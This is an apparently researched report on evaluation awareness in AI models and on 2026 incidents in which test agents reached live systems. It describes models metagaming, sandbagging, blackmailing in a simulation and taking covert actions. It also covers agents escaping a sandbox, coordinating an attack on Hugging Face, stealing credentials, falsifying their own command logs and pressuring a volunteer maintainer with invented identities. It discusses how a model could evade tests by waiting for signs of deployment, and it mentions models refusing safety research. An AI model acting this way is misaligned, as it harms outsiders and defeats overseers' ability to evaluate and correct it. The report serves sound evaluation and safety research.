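Showing that a model acted differently because it recognised a test is harder than showing that it can recognise one or that it mentioned one, since nobody can observe what it would have done otherwise in the same run. Researchers can look for evidence by changing how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping the task the same, or by matching test cases with similar live ones. Ability and mention are not enough, because a model that would recognise a test if asked may never consider whether it is in one while it works, and a model that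 mentions a test may carry on as before.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a broader habit called *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone grades or oversees it, as distinct from reasoning about the task. In one example on OpenAI's research blog, a model had instructions not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that anyone inspecting the conversation would see the code run, and decided to comply. It didn't need to work out whether it was in a test. An agent that reasoned this way in the housing office might follow the rules only where it expected someone to check.

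### Tests and production conversations with GPT-5.2

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reasoned in tests and in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The tests covered mathematics, programming and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend when it has an opportunity or a reason not to. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the complete records and judged whether each came from a test. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for awareness of being tested and for metagaming.

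| Measure | Tests | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the record a test | 98.9–100%, all kinds of test | 5.38% |
| Model says it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80%, alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Model metagames | 61.87–76.03%, alignment tests | 0.12% |

The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Evaluators could remove many of these features. Some of the production conversations it labelled as tests came from people informally trying out the model's abilities, so they were tests of a kind. Others came from students asking for help with assignments.

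The more than five-hundredfold difference in metagaming probably reflects more than artificiality. Alignment tests tend to involve rules, monitors and temptations, which give a model more reason to think about oversight than a request for a recipe does. In some of the capability tests, metagaming occurred in as few as 0.84% of runs. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new replies to real conversations, a method called deployment simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in production. The content and format of the older tests therefore probably caused much of the difference.

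The table also shows that the detector identified nearly all the alignment tests, while GPT-5.2 itself mentioned being tested in at most 27% of runs. In the other runs, it may not have considered whether it was being tested, or it may have recognised the test without writing that down.

### Why silence proves little

Work on o3, an earlier OpenAI model, shows how hard it is to choose between those explanations. During a period of training to improve o3's capabilities, which included no alignment tests, the share of alignment-test runs in which it said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Metagaming also increased in capability tests, and in at least one alignment test it rose steadily while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same. But o3 did not generally behave better as it metagamed more, and in many of the alignment tests its rate of misbehaviour rose or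 stayed high.

The effects of later training, which included safety training, varied widely between tests. In a test that pressured the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs by release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, which set an impossible programming task, metagaming barely changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The improvement on the log test could mean that o3 had learned to behave well for the reasons its developers intended, or that it had stopped writing its metagaming down. In March 2026 Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which.

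References to testing can be hard to find even in a model's written reasoning. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading or monitoring it, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. Souly and colleagues recorded no mentions of testing by GPT-5, but they could not see its reasoning, so this is very weak evidence that the model did not recognise the tests.

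Training a model not to mention tests could make matters worse, because it might only teach the model to avoid detection. Some evidence suggests that models are not yet good at this. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports an OpenAI-led experiment in which 13 models were told how to word their reasoning, for example to avoid certain keywords. They followed the instructions in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, depending on the model.

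That result is reassuring about deliberate disguise by those models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they could have recognised tests without showing it in their written reasoning, and the result may not hold for newer models. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

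### Evidence that suspicion improves behaviour

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) suggests that models behave better when they suspect a test. A model handling email for an invented company learned that an executive planned to shut it down, and that he was having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was being tested.

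This comparison cannot show that the belief caused the behaviour. Nobody assigned the model's belief in each run, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. For example, a model already reasoning towards blackmail might have been more likely to treat the scenario as real.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, addressed this problem more directly. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes how they counted "covert actions", such as lying, withholding information, secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited the models' reasoning to remove statements about being in a test, and less common when they added such statements. Editing a model's reasoning may disturb it in other ways, but an effect in both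 directions is good evidence that awareness of being tested made a difference.

The finding also makes the results of safety training in the same study harder to interpret. Training the models on rules against deception reduced covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini, across more than 180 test environments. But the training also made the models mention tests more explicitly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models recognising tests more often, and that part might disappear in live use, where they have less reason to suspect a test.

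*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, describes models searching for files with names like grader.py and reasoning about what the grader would reward. Hobbhahn concluded that traditional safety tests are now much less informative than they used to be. His examples justify concern, though a model that looks for the grader can still be wrong about what the grader rewards.

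### Evidence that it can make behaviour worse

But in a comparison that OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November 2026, six models all respected warnings less often in a safety test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The figures, reported by the Argentine news site Infobae, compare the models' results on the test, called "Respecting warnings", with their behaviour in similar situations from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

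In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, the models wrote that they were being tested, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. If suspecting a test always improved behaviour, the models should have scored higher in tests than in production.

Hsu and Arnesen found a likely explanation in how the models interpreted the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the aim was to respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred that it was to resist prompt injection. The overall rate was 46.1%. The two aims are easy to confuse because a warning in a file and a planted command can both look like text telling the agent what to do. An agent should heed a genuine warning and ignore a planted command, so a model that misreads the test may fail because it treats ignoring the warning as the correct response.

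This may not explain the whole gap. If every attempt had succeeded at the 61.3% rate, the overall rate would have risen by about 15 percentage points, which is more than the smallest gap between test and production but less than half the largest. This calculation assumes that the correct guess caused the success, but the cases where models guessed correctly may just have been clearer. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately, and six models from one developer are a small sample.

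The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI reports that models with better scores also tended to do better in production. A test can get every model's success rate wrong and still rank most models correctly. But the gap varied by 27 percentage points between models, so two models with similar scores could easily rank in the opposite order in live use. An agency might reasonably use the test to reject a model that does much worse than its rivals, but it should not read the score as the share of warnings that the model will heed at work.

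The Apollo experiments and the Codex comparison can both be right if a model that suspects a test shifts its behaviour towards what it thinks the evaluator wants. The desired behaviour is usually obvious in a test about lying or sabotage, but much less so in a test about an ambiguous line of text in a file. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a similar case in which a model recognises an alignment test but wrongly concludes that it should follow every instruction, including dangerous ones. If this account is correct, evaluators cannot assume that awareness makes a test result too favourable, and they need to know what the model thought the test was measuring.

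### Making a test harder to recognise

Souly and colleagues at AISI tried to reduce the problem by making the test more realistic. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage AI safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. Another model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's tools. The team built the simulation on Petri, an existing testing tool, and copied Claude Code's tools and working patterns by inspecting the requests the real product sends.

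They also separated two reasons a model might suspect a test. The environment can look artificial, for instance because a tool returns an implausible result. The task can also look like a test, because few real users ask for anything so sensitive. To tell these apart, the team took records of AISI staff using Claude Code for ordinary work, summarised each task, and ran the summaries through the simulation. This produced test runs with ordinary tasks in an artificial environment.

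The Claude models could barely tell these runs from the real records. Most did worse than chance, and the best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Better imitation had removed most of the suspicion caused by the environment, but the same models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the tasks involved higher stakes than the staff's everyday work.

Souly and colleagues argue that, despite this remaining suspicion, a model's behaviour in a test may still be a reasonable guide if the model would be just as suspicious of the same task in live use. The Codex comparison partly supports this, since the models sometimes suspected a test during real work. But they were suspicious far less often than in roughly matched test cases, so a similar task alone doesn't seem to produce the same level of suspicion.

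Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but the ones people reviewed were all false alarms. Across the scenarios, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%, respectively. The team treats the absence of sabotage as initial evidence only, because a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident it would not be caught.

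The model running the simulation could rewind a conversation and try another approach when the tested model refused or mentioned a test. Counting only the final version of each conversation would therefore favour runs in which the tested model expressed no suspicion, even though it might have suspected a test in some of them. The team reported averages across all versions as well as results for the final one.

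Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research in the simulation, and it also refused twice when AISI's researchers asked for help with their own projects. In one case, a researcher wanted to edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment when they were in a test. Sonnet 4.5 objected to tricking models about their situation and helped only after the researcher wrote a justification. The early Opus 4.5 refused even with the justification. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model's behaviour in a recognisable test may still carry over to real work.

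Anthropic has also tried to make tests more realistic, and it tracks realism with a measure that builds on AISI's. The *realism win rate* is how often an AI judge, shown a test record and a real one, mistakes the test for the real record. A perfect imitation would score about 50%. Giving the simulator real system prompts, tools and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios about reward hacking, which is satisfying a grader without doing the task as intended. The judge was still right about two-thirds of the time.

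Evaluators may also have to keep making such improvements to stop models from recognising tests more often. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a feedback loop in which developers train models on scenarios that resemble their tests, and the models then recognise the tests more easily. On one set of invented scenarios very similar to some used in training, the share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training. A new model may recognise a test that its predecessor did not, so evaluators would need to measure recognition again for each new model.

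### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness could also distort tests of what a model can do. In *deliberate underperformance*, or sandbagging, a model does worse than it can, seemingly to avoid the consequences of a high score. Such a model might help a criminal plan a cyber attack even though it failed at the same task in a test.

OpenAI and Apollo gave models questions along with information that a score above a certain level would block their deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately underperformed in 10.8% of runs, compared with 1.7% late in its capability training. In a second version of the test, a score below the same level would block deployment. Over the capability training, o3's reasoning about evaluation increased only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. This contrast is useful because a model that cannot answer the questions should do equally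 badly in both versions.

The effect on a capability score depends on how consistently a model underperforms. Suppose its true success rate is c and it deliberately fails in a share s of its runs, chosen independently of the task. The evaluator then observes a success rate of

c × (1 − s).

With a true success rate of 80% and s at o3's 10.8%, the observed rate would be about 71%. That would be a noticeable error in a benchmark, but an evaluator who runs the test several times and needs only one success would be unlikely to miss a dangerous ability. A model that failed on purpose every time it recognised a test would be a much bigger problem. If it recognised every run as a test, s would be 1, and the evaluator would never see a success, however many runs they did.

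Evaluators can train a copy of the model to succeed at the task, change the consequences of a high score, or give the model work that doesn't look like a test. They can also look for inconsistent results. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own high-level biology tests, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Another outside tester, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and underperformed.

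The scores don't establish that Astra underperformed on purpose, though it's possible. Testers use different tasks and graders, and a model can lose marks for ordinary reasons, as Mythos 5 did when it left small steps out of its answers. To show that Astra's underperformance was deliberate, a tester would need to change its incentive or its awareness of being tested and see whether the score changed.

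### Can a safe test resemble a dangerous deployment?

There may be a limit to how realistic tests can become. When evaluators test a model they don't yet trust, they have to restrict the harm it can do. But a useful deployment has to give the model some power to affect the world, including some power to do harm. A capable model could look for this difference. In the housing office, it might check whether a payment really reaches a bank, or whether a claimant's reply mentions something that only a real claimant would know.

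A model that was hiding bad intentions wouldn't need to classify every situation correctly. It could behave well whenever it was in doubt, and act only when it found an opportunity that no evaluator could safely have created. Suppose such a model mistakes a test for real use with probability m in each run, and misbehaves whenever it makes that mistake. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs expose it is

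1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a model failed to recognise 1.1% of tests, the GPT-5.2 detector's highest miss rate, 300 runs would expose it about 96% of the time. If it waited for stronger evidence of live use and so missed only 0.01% of tests, the same 300 runs would expose it only about 3% of the time. A few signs that appear in live use but never in tests are therefore more worrying than a high average rate of recognition.

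Such signs can accumulate over time. An agent that has worked in an office for months may have a long record of consistent emails, news and software updates, which an evaluator would struggle to invent. Evaluators also struggle to measure awareness before release, because they have no record of how the new model behaves when it has real power and so cannot check whether their measure works in that setting. They could build one simulation to represent a test and another to represent deployment, and see whether the model behaves differently in them. But both would still be safe, and the model might recognise both as tests.

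One reply is that present models have limited abilities, so evaluators may be able to put an upper bound on what these models notice. Skilled people could play a model trying to tell tests from deployment. If they could not reliably do so, a model of roughly human ability might not be able to either. This would be useful evidence, but people may miss signs that a model would notice, and evaluators would have to reset the bound as models improved.

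Another reply is to make tests indistinguishable from real use. Ivanov says he has built alignment tests that models could not tell from production data. He also argues that it would be acceptable for models to suspect a test all the time, as long as they cannot separate tests from everything else. A model that was always suspicious would gain nothing from its suspicion. However, it might stop suspecting a test after months of evidence that its work was real, and the Codex results suggest that constant suspicion could also make a model worse at its job.

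The argument also applies mainly to models that adjust their behaviour strategically. Many of the failures in Shapira and colleagues' field study came from confusion about who was in charge or what an action would do. Ordinary tests can still reveal failures of this kind, such as a model wiping its own email setup by mistake, because the model isn't deliberately delaying them until the test is over.

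How much more dangerous a deployment is than a test depends partly on what the deploying organisation lets the model do. The difference is small if a housing agency's AI agent can only read case files and draft replies, and it grows when the agency lets the agent send those replies or approve payments. Evaluators could remove the difference by connecting the model to real systems during the test, but any failure could then harm people outside the test.

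## What did the 2026 tests that reached live systems show?

In 2026, several tests accidentally let untrusted models attack strangers' computers. The investigations that followed give rare evidence of what agents do when a target is real, because no evaluator would knowingly run such a test. In the three best-documented cases, the agents were working on hacking tasks with some of their usual safeguards off, but they reached the internet in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox, Anthropic's were in a sandbox with an internet connection that nobody had noticed, and AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose.

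| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three breaches | AISI's cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Forbidden; the sandbox failed | Forbidden; open through a misconfiguration | Open by design |
| Safeguards off | Product safeguards and monitoring of reasoning | Classifiers and monitoring | Cyber classifiers |
| What the models seemed to believe | Many recognised that the target was out of scope | Mostly that the targets were simulated | Unclear |
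| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a later review | AISI's security team |

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents lacked the system prompts, classifiers and automatic reviews that protect its products. The monitors that read the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents were not running either.

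*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board and used it to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset.

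Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had found the flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

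Many agents recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned that using leaked credentials against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued in order to pursue its goal. Another hesitated until a different agent posted "GO", which it took as authorisation. Others left the message board because they considered the activity unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

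The figure of 700 agents can't be turned into a useful rate. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% of them used the message board, and agents that never found the board never had to decide whether to join the attack. More than half of those that did find it joined. But they shared methods, divided the work and urged one another on, so their decisions were far from independent, and the attack is statistically closer to one large event than to 700 separate ones.

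The first warning came in late May, well before the breach, when an OpenAI team saw agents in training leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert led to the investigation that connected the attack to OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors.

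Even the investigators had an incomplete record. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent under investigation had falsified part of the record of its own commands, though only on a small scale. Evaluators who rely on transcripts to find out what an agent did therefore have to prevent the agent from altering them.

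### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. Each of the six runs involved a capture-the-flag task in an environment run by Irregular, a security company. Claude was told in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models still had their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring.

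The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four it eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

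During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one that belonged to a security company. Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When real computers began installing the package, it mistook them for scripted parts of the test.

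An unreleased research model also scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into a company's system. Later in the run, it identified the system as real and unconnected to the exercise, and stopped.

The newest model was the one that stopped. Anthropic says this is consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. The models had different tasks and came across different evidence, and the research model may have found a clearer sign that its target was real.

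Mythos 5 wrongly believed that it was in a test and behaved worse as a result, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. This fits the explanation suggested by the Codex comparison, that a model which suspects a test does what it thinks the evaluator wants, which in a capture-the-flag task is to attack.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it can. The review covered every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in most of them it may never have come across a real system that looked like a target. To estimate that likelihood, Anthropic would need to count only the runs in which Claude came across such a system.

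The earliest of these incidents took place in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two organisations it had managed to contact by publication had not noticed anything. A lack of complaints from outsiders is therefore poor evidence that a test stayed within its limits.

OpenAI (2026) reports a very similar failure at Irregular. A model that had been told it had no internet access attacked a real website whose name matched that of its fictional target, then operated the site with credentials it found. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers, whom OpenAI doesn't name. Since models from at least two companies made the same mistake, the faulty environment probably explains more of the failures than anything specific to Claude.

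### The AI Security Institute's live runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. The agents therefore didn't have to break through a barrier to get online. AISI tested seven models in a total of 122 runs on two cyber ranges, with the developers' cyber classifiers off. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but according to OpenAI it didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

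In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test. The most serious were part of an attempted *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. A Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being told to.

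The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. General network monitoring had detected the data, as AISI had no system for monitoring the agents while they worked. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

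AISI's first analysis found mixed evidence on whether the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the evaluation. AISI also found errors in the prompts for some runs, which led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its scope. These errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents left the scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

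Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. At least one such action occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), 1 of Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. The comparison with those five is weak because they averaged only about nine runs each. A model that takes unauthorised actions in a fifth of its runs would have about a 13% chance of taking none in nine runs.

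The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. Some of the ten runs might therefore have stayed within scope if AISI had fully separated the agents.

The break-in at an Australian government agency, announced by the prime minister that September, is harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) identifies the target as the Medicare statistics portal and says that the OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files. It lists the break-in among incidents during testing, but doesn't describe the agent's task or safeguards. According to The Decoder, METR wants an investigation of any such incident to establish which model was involved, under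 what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. The Medicare incident shows that an agent reached a live government system, but without those details we can infer little about whether an agent doing office work would do the same.

### A simulation of the same temptation

In September 2026 AISI reported on whether OpenAI's models would attempt a supply-chain attack in a simulation. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never completed one, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the test's scope. The cyber classifiers were off, as in the live runs.

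The simulated and live results can't be compared closely, because only Sol has a published figure in both. None of its 35 live runs included a completed supply-chain attack. At the usual 95% confidence level, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, so the live runs neither confirm nor contradict the 6.3% from the simulation. Mythos 5, which accounted for most of the live behaviour, has no reported rate in the simulation.

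The starting points also differed. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the model in the simulation received a summary of earlier failed attempts. It therefore began at a point that an agent in a fresh run might never reach. If agents attack only after getting stuck in this way, the overall rate is

P(attack) = P(stuck) × P(attack | stuck).

If a tenth of fresh runs got stuck and then proceeded as the simulated runs did, Astra's overall rate would be about 3%, compared with the 29.2% AISI measured.

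In the simulation, Astra deceived a reviewer into accepting malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July refused it. Success in a simulation depends partly on how easy the evaluator has made the reviewer to fool, so counting attempts would be a better measure of the agent's propensity to attack than counting successes.

AISI considers the models' awareness of the simulation the main limitation, but it is unclear which way this skewed the results. Astra might have attacked more freely because it thought nobody could get hurt, as Mythos 5 seems to have done at Irregular, or it might have behaved more cautiously because it suspected it was being watched.

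In the simulation, AISI could change the instructions and observe the effect, which would have been unacceptable on the live internet. Even when AISI's new wording explicitly confined the task to a list of local systems, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. Unclear instructions therefore cannot explain all of the behaviour, although the reported results don't show how much the clearer wording helped.

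Astra also often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In ordinary work, a housing agency's agent could easily ask a manager for permission to open a restricted file, receive an automatic acknowledgement and open the file.

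OpenAI based a different test on the Hugging Face incident and got the opposite ranking. The test measured whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

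These results can all be correct. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI focused some of its training on the behaviours that had contributed to it, so Astra may have improved most in situations resembling that incident. Astra may also have detected that OpenAI was testing it. Whatever the reason, a model's tendency to exceed its scope doesn't seem to be a single quantity that one test can measure. A buyer would conclude that Astra was much safer than Sol from OpenAI's figures alone, and the reverse from AISI's alone.

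### How much carries over to ordinary work?

The incidents may show how capable agents tend to act when a boundary keeps them from a goal. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence (2026), called it "a major warning shot". If the incidents do show this tendency, the agents' persistence matters more than the hacking, and an agent in an office could be just as persistent with whatever access it has.

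Sceptics can reply that the testers asked for attacks, removed safeguards and, in Anthropic's case, told the model that everything around it was fictional. A housing agency's agent would have safeguards and no instruction to break into anything. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

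Believing that the setting was fictional explains Mythos 5's package well. It is a poor explanation for the Hugging Face attack, because the agents wrote that they were attacking a real third party. It also doesn't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. In two runs Opus 4.7 thought the real company was part of the exercise, but a person with the same instructions would probably have stopped to ask.

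The agents were looking for security flaws because their task was offensive, but agents have also broken rules during other work. In its investigation, OpenAI found that an agent assigned to recreate a software package had instead obtained the original and submitted a copy, after briefly considering whether this was allowed. OpenAI had also seen agents get around restrictions in ordinary internal use before the Hugging Face attack came to light.

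The missing safeguards are the strongest reason to doubt that the July incident predicts behaviour in live use. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, which strongly suggests that the July behaviour overstates what ChatGPT's users would see. The result is less reassuring for an agency that runs the same model with its own harness and prompt, because it doesn't show which part of ChatGPT's production system lowered the rate.

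The incidents therefore can't reliably predict how often office agents will misbehave, but they are useful evidence about the conditions that lead to misbehaviour. The agents had tasks they could not complete, no accepted way to give up, and more access than the work required. An office can create all three conditions by accident. Suppose the housing agency tells its agent to close every overdue case by Friday, and some cases lack a document that only the claimant has. The agent might report the problem, or it might look for another way to mark the cases as closed. The agency can make it more likely that the agent reports the problem by accepting an unfinished task as a valid result.

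### Realism and the safety of outsiders

AISI had a good reason to allow internet access. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a test without the internet may understate how much a model could help them. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. The risk fell on people who had no part in the decision, including a volunteer maintainer and companies that did not know about the test.

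AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. Mathur reports that by December it was running its hardest range, Zero Energy, without internet access. This protects outsiders, but it is another reason to think the range understates what a persistent attacker could do.

Evaluators can also wrongly believe that a test environment has no internet access. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents got out, and Anthropic believed that Irregular's environment had no connection. Both cases suggest that evaluators need to monitor agents even in environments they believe are sealed. OpenAI now requires monitoring of reasoning during all reinforcement learning (training from rewards) and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes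 that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Clearer instructions are an easier safeguard to add. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But clearer instructions also change what the test measures. An agent that respects a precise list of permitted systems may still overstep in an organisation that has no such list, so evaluators who want to study how agents handle unclear authority have to leave some permissions unclear. They can do this more safely in a simulation, although the model can then recognise the test more easily.

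Evaluators could also use real systems whose owners have agreed to take part, as AISI did with the staging copy of its own network. This solves the problem only for those owners, because an agent with a route to the internet can still reach other people's systems.

A monitor that blocks any action outside the agreed systems would allow more realistic tests without putting outsiders at as much risk. For a test of propensity, the blocked attempt may be enough, because it shows what the agent was willing to try. However, the evaluator would not find out whether the agent would have stopped by itself. Blocking the research model's first contact with a real company would have prevented the break-in, but Anthropic would not have learned that the model would stop once it realised the company was real.

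## Can tests forecast how often a failure will occur in use?

The incidents of 2026 show that an agent can break into a stranger's computer, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often an agent in an office would exceed its authority. The housing agency needs at least a rough estimate, because it would prepare differently for one failure a year than for one a day. To estimate the rate from a test, the agency would need enough runs to reveal a rare failure, and the mix of tasks in those runs would have to resemble its own work.

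### How little a clean result rules out

Suppose the agency runs its agent 3,000 times in a sandbox and sees no failures. Let p be the true chance of a failure in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have been only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

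p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives the limit of about 6% for the 50 corrupt requests that the agency's procurement agent refused. For 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.1%. If the agency's staff start 200,000 sessions a year, that allows up to 200 failures a year, though the true number may be zero. The agency would need 600,000 clean runs to bring the limit down to one failure a year.

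The rule also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure. If the evaluator catches only half of them, the limit doubles. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI made a larger allowance when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4. The rule of three would have given a limit of about 0.0004%. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten such behaviours. Their limit was therefore about 0.003%, nearly seven times as high.

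Related runs weaken the limit much more. Evaluators often write a modest number of scenarios and run each one many times. If the results of runs on the same scenario tend to agree, the effective number of independent runs is roughly

n / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

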